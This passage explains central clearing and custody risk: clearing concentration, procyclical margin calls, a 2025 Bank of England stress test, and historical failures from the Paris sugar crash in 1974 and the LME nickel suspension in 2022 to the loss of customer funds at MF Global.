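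The threshold of 15 dealers depends heavily on the assumption that all classes are equally risky. If the cleared class is twice as volatile as each of the other three, the threshold falls to six. The calculation also assumes that exposures in different classes are independent. If a bank that is losing to another on one product is usually losing to it on the rest, netting across products does little to reduce exposure, so clearing one product separately sacrifices little. The model also ignores collateral, so a clearing house that takes more margin than dealers would ask of each other could reduce actual losses even where the formula gives a higher exposure.

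A more realistic model of dealer networks doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for clearing, though. In *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, Garratt and Zimmerman dropped the assumption that everybody trades with everybody. According to FindKnowDo's *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing (with Lofchie Comment)*, they found that a clearing house always worsens expected netting in large networks where a few dealers have most of the links. They also found that clearing can raise the average exposure while making it less variable. A bank that can tolerate small losses but fears a huge one might well accept a higher average exposure in return for less variation.

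### How concentrated clearing is

Traders have good reason to prefer a big clearing house. They told ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, that they can net more of their trades, and so post less collateral, at a clearing house that handles more currencies and products (*First Annual Report of the Joint Monitoring Mechanism*, 2026). Smaller firms also find it expensive to maintain access to several clearing houses.

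The report shows how derivatives on euro interest rates were divided at the end of 2024 between clearing houses in the EU and the systemically important ones outside it, which for these products are in London. The amounts are notional, meaning the sums on which interest is calculated, and are far larger than what anyone could lose.

| Euro product | Approximate amount | EU share | London share |
|---|---|---|---|
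| Interest rate swaps | €82 trillion | 20% | 80% |
| Forward rate agreements | €40 trillion | 33% | 67% |
| Overnight index swaps | €53 trillion | 6% | 94% |
| Futures on the overnight rate (ESTR) | €0.5 trillion | 30% | 70% |
| Futures on the interbank rate (Euribor) | €2.1 trillion | 3% | 97% |

One firm, LCH, clears the London share of the first three products, and ICE Clear Europe clears the futures. ICE Clear Europe stopped clearing euro credit default swaps in 2023, and a sister firm in the United States now has about 60% of that market.

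ESMA worries that in a crisis a London clearing house could raise margins for EU banks or stop accepting some EU bonds as collateral, which would also put pressure on EU governments' debt. A recent EU law requires larger traders to keep a working account at an EU clearing house and to put a representative number of trades through it. Over 2025 the share of EU members' initial margin held in London fell from about 58% to 51%, mainly because they posted more in the EU; the amount in London hardly fell. Big banks have changed their habits very little. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, expects the accounts to make it easier to leave a London clearing house. It is less hopeful that they would limit the damage if one failed, because a bank can open the account and still leave most of its positions in London.

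Spreading trades over more clearing houses also achieves less than it seems to, because the same large banks are members of many of them. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world rehearsed the failure of an imaginary bank to which they were all exposed. They practised hedging the bank's positions and auctioning them off, and most also practised moving its clients, according to the supervisors' account in EIN Presswire's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation*. They did this at the same time to expose bottlenecks that separate drills would miss.

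One member's failure can also empty the default funds of several clearing houses at once. Suppose a surviving bank has paid 6 into each of five funds, and the failure empties all five. The bank loses 30, and the five clearing houses can ask it for another 30 in the same week. The funds are legally separate, but this is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components that people had counted as independent.

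### Margin calls in a crisis

Clearing houses base initial margin on how much prices have been moving, so they ask for more when markets are volatile. For example, if an asset's price has a daily standard deviation of 1% and its moves follow a bell curve, a $1 billion position needs about $33 million of margin (3.3%) to cover all but the worst 1% of two-day outcomes. If the standard deviation rises to 3%, the margin rises to $99 million.

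The trader has taken on no new risk and may even have made money on the position, but it has to find another $66 million, often by the next morning. If it sells assets to raise the cash, prices move further and margins go up again. Economists call this procyclicality. Variation margin goes to the winners, although the losers may have to sell assets to pay it, while initial margin stays at the clearing house.

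In March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, daily calls for variation margin rose from about $25 billion to a peak of $140 billion, according to *Review of margining practices* (2022), a joint study by three global standard setters, the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO. Initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion over the month, and members left an extra $115 billion at the clearing houses on top of what they had to post. Total collateral grew by about 40% from the February average, and slightly less than half of it was cash.

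The peak increase in initial margin came mostly from volatility and how the clearing houses' models reacted to it, and less from changes in what people were trading. Initial margin on uncleared derivatives stayed fairly stable through the same weeks, probably because the standard model for them is deliberately conservative in calm times. So the jump came partly from how clearing houses had chosen to set margin. Traders mostly avoided fire sales, but central banks had stepped in to support funding markets, and it is hard to know what would have happened without that support.

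American tariffs caused another surge in margin in April 2025. Required initial margin on swaps, futures and credit default swaps rose by $51.4 billion that month, or about 7%, to a record $766.1 billion, according to the trade press report *Tariff rout lifts required IM by $51bn*. That rise was far smaller than the one in March 2020. But peak variation margin calls at 14 clearing houses came to a combined $129.6 billion that quarter, more than the same group had collected at the start of the pandemic, according to *Tariff volatility triggers record margin calls at global CCPs*.

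Two American clearing houses set margin records in the second quarter of 2026. The Options Clearing Corporation, which clears American share options, held $223 billion of initial margin after a 38.1% rise (Walker, *OCC initial margin hits record $223bn after 38.1% surge*, 2026). The main clearing house for American shares made a margin call of $27.6 billion, its largest yet (Walker, *NSCC issues record $27.6bn margin call in Q2*, 2026). Margin also rises when people trade more, so these records aren't a reliable measure of market stress.

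A clearing house could reduce swings in margin by asking for more in quiet times, but that makes trading more expensive every day to guard against a crisis that may be years away. Many have instead switched from older margin models, which tested positions against a fixed list of price moves, to models that estimate likely losses from past prices. Clancy (2026) reports in *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models* that banks say the newer models avoid some sudden jumps but are harder to predict and sometimes set margin too low.

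### A recent stress test

The Bank of England published its latest test of the three British clearing houses in December 2025. The test assumed a market shock with a probability of about 1 in 3,500. British shares fall 16% and Brent crude oil falls 17% in two days, and the yield on ten-year British government bonds rises by 0.79 percentage points in five days. At each clearing service, the two members whose failure would do the most damage then default together.

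All three clearing houses had enough money. ICE Clear Europe used 19% of the surviving members' default fund and LME Clear, which handles metals, used 12%. LCH needed very little. The Bank then added the cost of selling positions that are large for their market, assuming a clearing house could sell only a quarter of a normal day's volume each day. The figures rose to 39% at ICE and 53% at LME Clear, and LCH's currency service rose from zero to 16%. These higher figures are less certain, because nobody can observe the cost of such a sale in advance, and the Bank thinks its method may overstate that cost for some rarely traded contracts.

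The 19% figure for ICE applies if none of the failed members' clients could move ("port") to another member. If all of them could, ICE's own capital would cover the remaining loss, and the surviving members would pay nothing.

The Bank also used a simpler model to run about 1,000 severe scenarios, picked from 50,000 simulated ones. Fewer than 10 of these used up all the money that any clearing house had collected in advance. This is reassuring, but the Bank based the simulations on past price moves, and a crisis could bring moves unlike past ones.

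The exercise tested whether clearing houses could absorb losses, but it didn't fully test whether they would have cash on time. A clearing house can own plenty of bonds and still be unable to pay its members by noon if it can't sell the bonds or borrow against them. The Bank last ran a full test of this in 2023 and this time relied on a questionnaire. It did estimate that the shock would trigger about £90 billion in variation margin calls on members, but banks would get back nearly all of what they paid, leaving them about £2.5 billion short as a group. Initial margin calls would be only £8.4 billion, but about £7 billion of that would leave the wider financial system.

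The Bank deliberately used positions from 26 March 2025, a week before the tariff turmoil, so that margins wouldn't already have risen in response to similar shocks. That makes the test harder, but the results apply to the clearing houses before one of the biggest rounds of margin calls on record. The main test also covers only losses from members' failures, not the effects of a cyberattack or a bad investment by the clearing house itself. The Bank did check what would happen if the same two banks failed at all three British clearing houses, but those banks would probably be failing at clearing houses in other countries too. The next public test is due in 2027.

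All 16 clearing houses in ESMA's previous stress test passed. But *Six CCPs fail to cover concentration risk in Esma stress test* reports that six had set aside far less than ESMA estimated it would cost to sell off large positions, with the biggest gaps in commodity derivatives. ESMA began another test in April 2026 and plans to finish it in early 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA announces sixth stress test exercise for CCPs* (2026).

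## Clearing houses that failed or nearly failed

Stress tests assume that a clearing house will follow its own rules when a member can't pay. In 1974, the Paris clearing house broke its rules by continuing to register trades for a broker that had stopped meeting its margin calls. It then pressed the government to close the market, and never recovered. The two other known failures, in Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong, happened within the next 13 years, and a few clearing houses have nearly failed since then.

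In all three failures, one trader or one broker's clients had built up a very large position on one side of the market. Traders who have agreed to buy are "long" and gain when the price rises, while traders who have agreed to sell are "short" and gain when it falls.

### Sugar in Paris, 1974

The Caisse de Liquidation des Affaires en Marchandises cleared every trade on the Paris Commodity Exchange, which mainly traded white sugar futures. Bignon and Vuillemey reconstructed its failure from the archives of two French ministries, the Bank of France and the Paris Chamber of Commerce. They found the positions of all the brokers, three months of margin payments by the broker that failed, and a handwritten book with the finances of each of that broker's clients. The clearing house was publicly listed, so they also collected ten years of its daily share prices.

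The price of sugar rose from 1,300 francs a ton in November 1973 to about 8,100 a year later, as shops in several countries ran out of it. Monthly trading in Paris grew from 54,000 tons at the end of 1971 to 1.9 million three years later. Most sellers were sugar producers and brokers. Many buyers were private individuals who hoped the price would keep rising.

One broker, Maurice Nataf, attracted many of these buyers. He held 9% of the clearing house's open position in January 1974, 20% in April and 56% at the start of December, on behalf of about 600 clients. The clearing house knew little or nothing about who they were or whether they could pay.

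The clearing house did raise its initial margin over the year, from 140 francs a ton to 800, and the margin stayed at roughly 10% of the price, compared with 2% in London. For each day, Bignon and Vuillemey used the previous 200 days of prices to estimate a loss that the next day's move would exceed only 2% of the time, and the margin was usually well above it. But every broker paid the same amount per ton, however large its position. The clearing house could charge a particular broker more, but according to a confidential Bank of France report it never did.

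A 10% margin covers one bad day if the clearing house can sell the position the next morning. The exchange limited how far the price could move in a day, and between 21 November and 2 December sugar fell to that limit seven times, losing 21% in all. Hardly anyone wanted to buy at the limit price. Some of Nataf's clients had sent orders to sell and stopped paying margin, although nobody had carried out the orders. Others hadn't known that their broker could ask them for more money. By 2 December about half of them owed Nataf more than they had deposited.

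Nataf's account at the clearing house went 2 million francs short on 25 November. That wasn't alarming at first, because he had posted 74 million in initial margin and a postal strike had made late payments common. But the shortfall kept growing, even though he came up with another 21 million. The clearing house still registered his trades, including 130 purchases. The clearing house declared him in default on 2 December, when the shortfall had used up all his initial margin. It could have sold part of his position on 27 November, when the price didn't hit the limit, or hedged some of it in London or New York.

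### Why the Paris clearing house waited

Once Nataf couldn't pay, the Paris clearing house no longer had a matched book, and its shareholders would bear his losses until their money ran out. It had no default fund and no power to ask the other members for more money. Bignon and Vuillemey calculated what the shareholders would have left at different settlement prices for the open contracts.

| Settlement price, francs per ton | Loss to the clearing house | Left for shareholders |
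|---|---|---|
| About 7,400 | 0 | 31.8 million |
| 6,217 (price on 2 December) | 8.1 million | 23.7 million |
| 5,920 or less | 31.8 million or more | 0 |

Nataf could pay if the price was above about 6,300 francs, and the clearing house's shareholders then lost nothing. If the price was below 5,920 francs, the shareholders had already lost everything, so a further fall would hurt only other people. The clearing house, like Nataf, therefore stood to gain from giving the price time to recover. Bignon and Vuillemey call this risk-shifting, because the owners keep the gains from a gamble while others bear the losses beyond a certain point.

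The figure of 7,400 comes from Article 22 of the sugar market's rules, which required everyone to settle at the average price of the last 20 trading days if an exceptional event such as a war closed the market. Nataf would have been in profit at that price. On 3 December the French commerce minister suspended trading at the urging of the clearing house and the brokers' association, whose president ran the firm with the second-largest long position.

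The sugar dealers were mostly short, so Article 22 would have cost them most of what they had gained. They offered to take over Nataf's contracts at 6,217 francs, which would have cost the shareholders about a quarter of their equity and let the market reopen, but the clearing house refused. The dealers later offered 5,700 and kept that offer open after the market price had dropped far below it, but the clearing house refused that too.

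Risk-shifting explains the second refusal better than the first. At 5,700 the shareholders would have lost everything anyway, so they had nothing more to lose by hoping for Article 22. But the first offer would have left them 23.7 million francs. If losing in court meant losing all 31.8 million, refusing was worthwhile only if they put their chance of winning above 23.7/31.8, or about 75%. They may have been that confident, since a commercial court upheld the closure on 11 December. The people in charge may also have had their own reasons to refuse, because brokers with long positions dominated the clearing house's governance and its president's own firm had a small long position.

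The shareholders do not seem to have been reckless during the boom. Bignon and Vuillemey studied eight increases in initial margin and found that in the days around them, the clearing house's shares gained on average 2.3% more than the stock market's movements would imply. Higher margins reduce fees by discouraging trading, so investors who thought failure impossible should have disliked them. Eight events are a small sample, but the result suggests that the owners wanted more caution until the losses were close.

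Bignon and Vuillemey name three causes of the failure: buyers who couldn't pay, a position that nobody limited, and a clearing house that gained from delay. London and New York help to test the first cause. Sugar prices rose and fell in the same way there, but diversified financial firms did much of the trading, and neither market's clearing house failed. The third cause is harder to prove because the evidence for it is what the managers did, rather than any record of what they were thinking.

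An appeal court rejected the use of Article 22 in February 1975. In June the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the minister should not have closed the market, and the government replaced the clearing house's board. By then sugar cost about 1,450 francs. In December the parties signed a settlement that gave sellers a price of 6,017 francs, much less than they could have earned if their contracts had continued. Associations of sugar and beet producers contributed 15 million francs and the brokers 28 million. The large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each, and the state paid nothing directly. The sugar market reopened in January 1976 with a new clearing house.

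### Palm oil in Kuala Lumpur, 1984

The Malaysian failure almost certainly happened in 1984, although Bignon and Vuillemey and BIS date it to 1983. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021), dates the defaults to 13 and 14 March 1984 and draws on newspaper reports from that month.

The Kuala Lumpur Commodities Clearing House guaranteed trades on the world's only palm oil futures exchange. Poor harvests and strong demand raised the price by 275% between July 1983 and mid-January 1984. That month the trader Loo Cheng Ghee began selling palm oil futures through the broker Sakapp, and by late February he had a large short position.

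On 22 February the clearing house asked Sakapp to restrict its trading. Loo then spread his trades over five other brokers. Many of his contracts came due in March, and since he had no palm oil to deliver, he had to buy offsetting contracts, which pushed the price up further against him. The exchange limited trading on 12 March, and over the next two days all six of his brokers defaulted.

It isn't clear how the clearing house set its margins. Each broker paid a deposit against its own positions, but there was no shared fund to cover losses. Some people who ran the exchange and the clearing house held palm oil positions themselves, and reportedly felt too conflicted to act when others warned them about Loo. The government's commissioner for commodities trading had no power to step in.

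The Reserve Bank of Australia doesn't say how large the losses were or who bore them. Trading resumed after a week, with the price of palm oil down by more than half, but a year later volumes were still over 95% lower. The Reserve Bank concludes that all three failures followed the rapid reversal of a large price rise. That doesn't fit Kuala Lumpur very well, because Loo was short, so the rise hurt him, and his brokers defaulted before the price collapsed.

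### Hong Kong and Chicago, October 1987

The Hong Kong Futures Exchange started trading futures on the Hang Seng share index in 1986. The index rose 55% in the first nine months of 1987, and daily trading in the futures grew more than nineteenfold between May 1986 and September 1987.

Robert Ng and a handful of business associates held more than half of the long positions. They traded through few members, so three members held half of all long positions. Four members held about 80% of the short positions, mostly for arbitrageurs, who had bought shares and sold the more expensive futures to profit from the difference.

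Three organisations shared the work of a clearing house. The exchange ran the market, a separate firm set the margins, and the Futures Guarantee Corporation guaranteed the trades, with no shared default fund behind it. Initial margin was about 8% of a contract's value. On Monday 19 October the index fell about 11%. The exchange raised margins the same day and collected over 96% of the extra margin it called for.

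That night the American stock market fell by 22.6%, and Hong Kong closed its stock and futures exchanges for the remaining four days of the week. Members failed to pay nearly 30% of the margin they still owed for Monday's losses. The unpaid amount was more than the guarantor had.

One option was to cancel the futures contracts at a price above the market, which would have spared the buyers. But the arbitrageurs needed the profit on their futures to offset the fall in their shares. Without it they would have had to sell the shares, which would have pushed the index down further, and a failure in the futures market could easily have caused a second stock market crash.

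Instead, the government, the guarantor's shareholders and the members of the exchange agreed on a HK$2 billion package so that the guarantor could keep its promises. According to the BIS, the government put in HK$1 billion, which may have been half the package. When the markets reopened on 26 October, the index fell 33% and the futures 44%. Ng and other clients didn't pay, and 45 members defaulted. Some of them paid late, but the exchange had to sell off the positions of 34 members and used the rescue money to cover the losses.

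The American clearing houses survived the same week with difficulty. According to the BIS, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Options Clearing Corporation had trouble collecting the higher margins they asked for. Bignon and Vuillemey cite work by the economist Ben Bernanke on how the Federal Reserve kept American clearing institutions intact. Their survival is therefore weaker evidence of the strength of clearing houses than it first appears.

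### Electricity in Stockholm, 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded for himself, was a direct member of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. He had used futures to bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. In September 2018, weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy widened it. On 10 September he failed to pay a margin call in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

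Nasdaq had based his margin on the largest two-day price moves of the past year plus a buffer, and had given him a 50% discount because the two prices usually moved together. If each side of his bet needed 10 of margin on its own, the discount would reduce the total from 20 to 10. If the prices then moved against him by 10 on each side, he would lose 20, with only 10 of margin to cover it. Nasdaq also didn't require extra margin for the size of his position, although it made up a large part of a market that had been shrinking for a decade.

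Nasdaq auctioned his portfolio among four other members. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). The default waterfall for commodities covered the loss as follows.

| Layer | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Clearing's own first layer | €7 million | €7 million |
| Fund from the surviving commodities members | €166 million | €107 million |

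When a trader's bet failed and he defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in 2018, the other members lost about 64% of their default fund. They had two business days to cover the loss or face default themselves, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default*. Some firms later wondered whether they should have to share such losses, according to the trade press report *After Nasdaq, cracks appear in foundation of clearing*. The clearing house wasn't close to running out of money, because it still had more capital and a general default fund to draw on.

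In January 2021 Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for serious deficiencies (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). PostTrade 360 reported that an administrative court in Stockholm later upheld the fine. The regulator had found an error in how Nasdaq's margin system was set up, and some foreign newspapers linked the error to the loss. Finansinspektionen (2021) replied that it had neither examined nor established such a link. The discount and the missing charge for size are therefore better explanations for the loss than the error, though they are BIS's reading of the case, not the regulator's finding.

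### Nickel in London, 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) and its clearing house, LME Clear, belong to the same group. In March 2022 the price of nickel for delivery in three months more than tripled between a Friday and the following Tuesday. The times and prices below come from the *Final Notice* (2025), in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, set out its case against the exchange.

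| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 01:00 | just under $30,000 | trading opens |
| 7 March, 18:59 | $50,300 | trading closes |
| 8 March, 04:49 | $60,000 | staff switch off the price bands |
| 8 March, 05:44 | $70,000 | |
| 8 March, 06:08 | $101,365 | peak |
| 8 March, 06:33 | $80,010 | |
| 8 March, 08:15 | | exchange suspends nickel trading |

Price bands are automatic limits that reject orders too far from the recent price. The exchange's staff saw them as protection against typing errors and faulty trading programs. Early on Monday the Hong Kong team, which watched the market during the London night, widened nickel's main band from $2,350 to $6,000 because it was rejecting genuine orders. Senior managers in London discussed the price all day and considered suspending trading, but decided to wait.

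By Monday evening they understood that a further rise could make several members default the next morning, but they went off duty without telling the Hong Kong team any of this. When the bands again blocked genuine orders that night, fairly junior staff turned them off, as they had in other volatile periods. Their routine warning emails went to inboxes that nobody read at night. A board member woke at about 05:30 and saw the price on his phone.

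LME Clear's margin calls had reached a record $3.5 billion on Friday and $5.1 billion on Monday morning, and some members had paid late. A call based on a price of $80,000 would have been about $20 billion and would probably have caused several defaults. The exchange avoided this by cancelling all of Tuesday's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion, at 12:05 that day. It kept the nickel market shut until 16 March.

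The cost fell on traders who had sold nickel that morning at prices their buyers had accepted. The investment firm Elliott said it lost $456 million in profit, the trading firm Jane Street said it lost $15 million, and both went to court. The High Court ruled against them on every ground (Swift and Bright, 2023, *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange*). The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. One of its judges, Stephen Males, called the price spike "a once in a generation event", according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their claims, according to LME's *Judicial review*.

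The exchange was less exposed to legal claims than an ordinary company would be. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that a statute protects it from paying damages for its actions as a regulator, except in human rights claims. Although the judges accepted that it had acted lawfully and rationally, it is also a commercial firm and had its own interest in the outcome, because a wave of defaults would have hit its sister company.

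In March 2025 the FCA fined the exchange £9,245,900 for inadequate controls, its first enforcement action against a British exchange. The exchange had taken more than two months to tell the regulator that its staff had switched off the bands. The FCA didn't suggest that the exchange had meant to mislead anyone.

The Paris clearing house and the LME both tried to set aside a market price that threatened their members. France's higher courts rejected the Paris attempt, while the English courts upheld the LME's. The LME's rules let it cancel any trade when it considered this appropriate. The Paris rule, Article 22, required an exceptional event and was never meant to cover a fall in the price of sugar. It would also have moved money from the sellers to the buyers, whereas the LME only undid one morning's trades.

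### The defaults that clearing houses absorbed

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it had derivatives at clearing houses around the world. All but one sold or transferred Lehman's positions within weeks without using up the collateral it had posted. The largest portfolio that BIS describes was in London and contained 66,390 interest rate swaps with a notional value of $9 trillion. Closing it out used about a third of the collateral Lehman had posted there, so neither the clearing house nor its other members lost anything.

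Aas's portfolio was tiny by comparison, but it cost the other members €107 million. Lehman's swaps partly offset one another and traded in an even larger market, so the clearing house could hedge them and then find buyers. Aas had a single bet in a small market. If a clearing house needs eight days to sell a position instead of two, the typical price move over that time is about twice as large (assuming daily moves are independent), and the clearing house's own selling may push the price down further.

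In BIS's account, two less famous cases had little to do with a concentrated bet. In 1999, a devaluation of Brazil's currency made two members of a clearing house there default, and the clearing house almost failed. In 2013, a small Korean broker defaulted after a trading error in a fairly calm market, and the other members of its clearing house had to pay more than $40 million to refill the default fund.

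### Does the usual explanation hold?

The usual explanation of these failures is that one trader had too large a position, margin lagged behind volatility, and the guarantor acted too slowly.

| Case | Position | Initial margin | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 1974 | 56% with one broker | kept up with volatility but ignored size | a week's delay |
| Kuala Lumpur 1984 | one trader, six brokers | unclear | a request to one broker three weeks before the defaults |
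| Hong Kong 1987 | over half of long positions with one group | less than the first day's fall | higher margin the same day |
| Nasdaq 2018 | one trader in a small market | reduced by a 50% discount | default declared the next morning |
| LME 2022 | very large positions, mostly off the exchange | calls so large that they threatened members | bands off for over three hours |

A large position is the only factor that appears in every row. Margin was clearly too low in Hong Kong and at Nasdaq, but not in Paris. In London, the bigger danger was that members couldn't pay what the clearing house was about to ask for. Nasdaq acted quickly, but its members still lost most of their fund. Delay made things worse in Paris, but the clearing house probably couldn't have sold all of Nataf's position within a few days even if it had started on time.

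A large position doesn't predict failure by itself, though. A few brokers had often held a large share of the Paris market in earlier years without bringing down the clearing house. Clearing houses elsewhere must also have had members whose dominant positions closed without trouble, but histories rarely cover them.

In three of the cases the clearing house also couldn't see the full risk. The one in Paris didn't know who Nataf's clients were, and Loo hid the size of his position by using six brokers. The LME couldn't see the large private contracts that the FCA later identified as the biggest cause of the nickel spike, and it now makes members report such positions every week. Many modern clearing houses charge more margin for large positions, which would have helped in Paris and at Nasdaq. But they set it separately for each member, and Bignon and Vuillemey point out that this misses the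 combined risk when several members make the same bet.

No member default as large as Aas's appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, despite record margin calls in both years. Smaller defaults may get little attention when the member's own margin covers the loss. Trading at the American exchange group CME stopped in November 2025, but the cause was a technical outage.

Default funds have since grown to a record $107.2 billion across 24 clearing houses at the end of 2025, according to *CCP default funds grew to record size ahead of Iran war*. The largest losses that clearing houses expect from a default under stress are much smaller than that total, but each fund covers only its own clearing house or service. According to FIA's *CCP Tracker Update Q4 2025 Highlights*, the Options Clearing Corporation estimated that it could lose $9.9 billion if one member failed and $17.2 billion if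 two did.

*CCP Global simulated default exercise points to resilience of clearing members* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that 35 of the 36 clearing houses in the industry's November 2025 default rehearsal hedged or closed out the imaginary bank's positions. The rehearsal is a good test of whether staff know the procedure, but a poor guide to the price clearing houses would get in a real default, because the bidders didn't have to put up any money.

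## Custodians and escrow agents that lost their clients' assets

A clearing house can fail while following its own rules, because it promises to cover losses that nobody can know in advance. A custodian has an easier job. It holds assets that belong to its clients and only has to give them back, so in principle it need never lose any. Custodians have still lost billions of dollars of client money, mostly by using it for something else, and in one recent case nobody could work out whose money was missing.

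### One account and one ledger

Many custodians put all their clients' money into one pooled bank account and keep a ledger that lists each client's share. American financial-technology companies call this an FBO ("for benefit of") account. *Chapter 11 Trustee's Second Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024), written by the trustee of the failed payments firm Synapse, explains that such an account lets a company manage its users' money without becoming the legal owner. The bank sees a single balance, and only the ledger shows, for example, that $300 of it belongs to Ann and $5,000 to Ben.

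A custodian's account may hold less than the ledger's total, or the ledger may be too inaccurate to rely on. If only the money is short, clients can share what is left in proportion to their claims. But nobody knows the proportions when the ledger is bad, and the money may sit in the bank for months while people argue about it.

Suppose a custodian owes its clients 100 and the account holds 80. If it stops payments and shares out the money, every client gets 80%. But suppose it keeps paying until some clients have withdrawn 40 in full. The others, with claims of 60, share the remaining 40 and get 67%. In general, if the custodian owes L, holds P and first pays out w in full, the clients who stayed get

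(P − w) / (L − w).

After withdrawals of 60, the remaining clients get 50%, and after 80 they get nothing. Even a client who thinks the first bad rumour is probably false therefore has good reason to run, because withdrawing is little trouble and staying could lose them a fifth of their money or more. The total loss is still 20, but the run shifts it onto the clients who react last.

Bankruptcy law freezes a failed custodian's accounts and lets its estate reclaim some recent withdrawals. Coinmetro, an Estonian exchange, withdrew about $1.2 million from the American crypto custodian Prime Trust in the last few days before Prime Trust failed in 2023. Protos' *Coinmetro declares bankruptcy, blames years-old failure of provider* reports that Prime Trust's estate later sued to get the money back.

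### LandAmerica: money that nobody could withdraw

In the United States, an investor who sells a building can postpone the tax on the gain by exchanging the building for another under section 1031 of the tax code. An intermediary, acting as a kind of escrow agent, holds the sale money until the investor buys the new property. LandAmerica 1031 Exchange Services, a subsidiary of the country's third-largest title insurer, was one such intermediary. The law firm Cozen O'Connor recalls that practitioners thought these intermediaries were very unlikely to go bankrupt, since they did little except hold other people's money.

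But its contracts let it invest that money, and it bought auction rate securities, which are long-term debt whose interest rate is set at regular auctions. An owner who wants cash sells at the next auction, which works only if there are enough buyers. The auctions stopped drawing enough buyers in February 2008, according to an account of a later suit against the company's directors in The Title Report, a trade publication.

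LandAmerica filed for bankruptcy that November with 450 exchanges unfinished. Garvey Schubert Barer's *Failure of IRC 1031 Exchange Qualified Intermediary Highlights Risks* (2008) repeats the company's claim that its assets were worth enough to cover every client's balance, but that it could neither sell the securities nor borrow against them. Even if the claim was true, a client who had to pay for a new building that week could not get the money from LandAmerica.

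RVANews' *How Much Will LandAmerica’s 1031 Customers Recover?* reports that the judge ruled the 450 clients were creditors who had to wait in line for the company's assets. How much clients recovered seems to have depended heavily on the type of account. The ActiveRain blog post *LandAmerica settlement leaves guidance on how to handle proceeds*, a weaker source, gives projected payments of 25 cents on the dollar for clients in the common pool, 70 cents for those with segregated accounts and 97 cents for those who had specified an escrow account.

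In October 2010 Citigroup, which had sold LandAmerica the securities, agreed to buy them back for $95.5 million (JD Supra (2010)). According to a law-firm blog post, *Citigroup Global Markets to Pay Back $95.5M Over ARS Sold to LandAmerica*, the securities had been worth about $120 million, and clients then expected to recover a little over half of their losses. According to Golenbock, the law firm that represented the trustee, a judge later found that clients had recovered all of their lost funds, plus 66% of the further damage the failure had caused them.

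### MF Global: a surplus that wasn't there

American law requires futures brokers to keep the margin they collect from customers separate from their own money, a rule called segregation. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, sued MF Global, a large broker, after it collapsed in 2011. The regulator's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* describes how segregation worked there.

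A broker must always have enough in its segregated accounts to pay everything it owes the customers whose money is held there. That amount changes through the day as prices move, so brokers add some of their own money as a cushion. They can withdraw the cushion, but they can never use the customers' money for themselves. Both sums sit in the same accounts. MF Global calculated the size of the cushion only once a day, for the previous evening, so anyone who made a withdrawal in the afternoon was relying on an old figure.

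MF Global used to borrow less than $50 million at a time from its clients' accounts, according to SIPC's *Status Update From The Office Of James W. Giddens* (2012), a report from the trustee who wound up the firm. This did no visible harm for a while, but as the firm ran short of cash it took far more, apparently assuming the money would be back by evening.

It ran short because its chief executive, Jon Corzine, a former governor of New Jersey, had used borrowed money to build up a large position in European government bonds. As the euro crisis worsened, the firm had to post more and more margin on them. On 24 October 2011 a rating agency downgraded its parent company, and the next day the parent announced a quarterly loss of $191 million. Customers withdrew their money while banks and clearing houses demanded more collateral.

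The CFTC compared what MF Global told its regulators about the segregated accounts with what was in them at the close of each day.

| Day | MF Global's report | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 26 October | surplus of $116 million | deficit of over $298 million |
| Thursday 27 October | surplus of over $200 million | deficit of over $413 million |
| Friday 28 October | none by Sunday afternoon | deficit of about $900 million |

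Wednesday's figure was wrong because staff had failed to record $415 million of withdrawals properly. Thursday's was wrong because someone in the treasury department said the accounts were due another $540 million, and the reporting department added it without seeing any documents.

On Friday morning JPMorgan refused to help MF Global sell assets until the firm covered its London affiliate's overdrafts. The assistant treasurer, Edith O'Brien, moved $200 million from a customer account at JPMorgan to one of the firm's own accounts there and sent $175 million of it on to London. "The only place I had the 175 million, ok, was in seg," she told a colleague the next day on a recorded line, referring to segregated customer funds. The money had already gone when JPMorgan noticed where it had come from and asked for a letter confirming that the transfers were legal, which nobody at MF Global ever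 signed.

When MF Global went into liquidation, about $1.6 billion of its customers' money was missing. The Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform* attributes about $900 million of this to domestic accounts and $700 million to trading on foreign exchanges. Customers who traded abroad had weaker protection because the rules let a broker set aside less than it owed them. The trustee also had to go to court in London over whether English law required the firm to segregate their money. *Testimony of James W. Giddens* (2012) reports that by August 2012 customers on American exchanges had received about 80% of their money and those on foreign exchanges about 5%.

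Final payments to customers began in April 2014 (SIPC 2014). SIPC's *Customers See Full Assets Restored as MF Global Liquidation Ends* (2016) puts the total at $6.9 billion, or 100% of the claims the trustee allowed, and presents this as proof that the law works well. That reading is generous, because segregation had already failed and customers could get everything back only because the rest of the firm had plenty of assets. The firm's ordinary outside creditors got 95%, which is very unusual in a bankruptcy.

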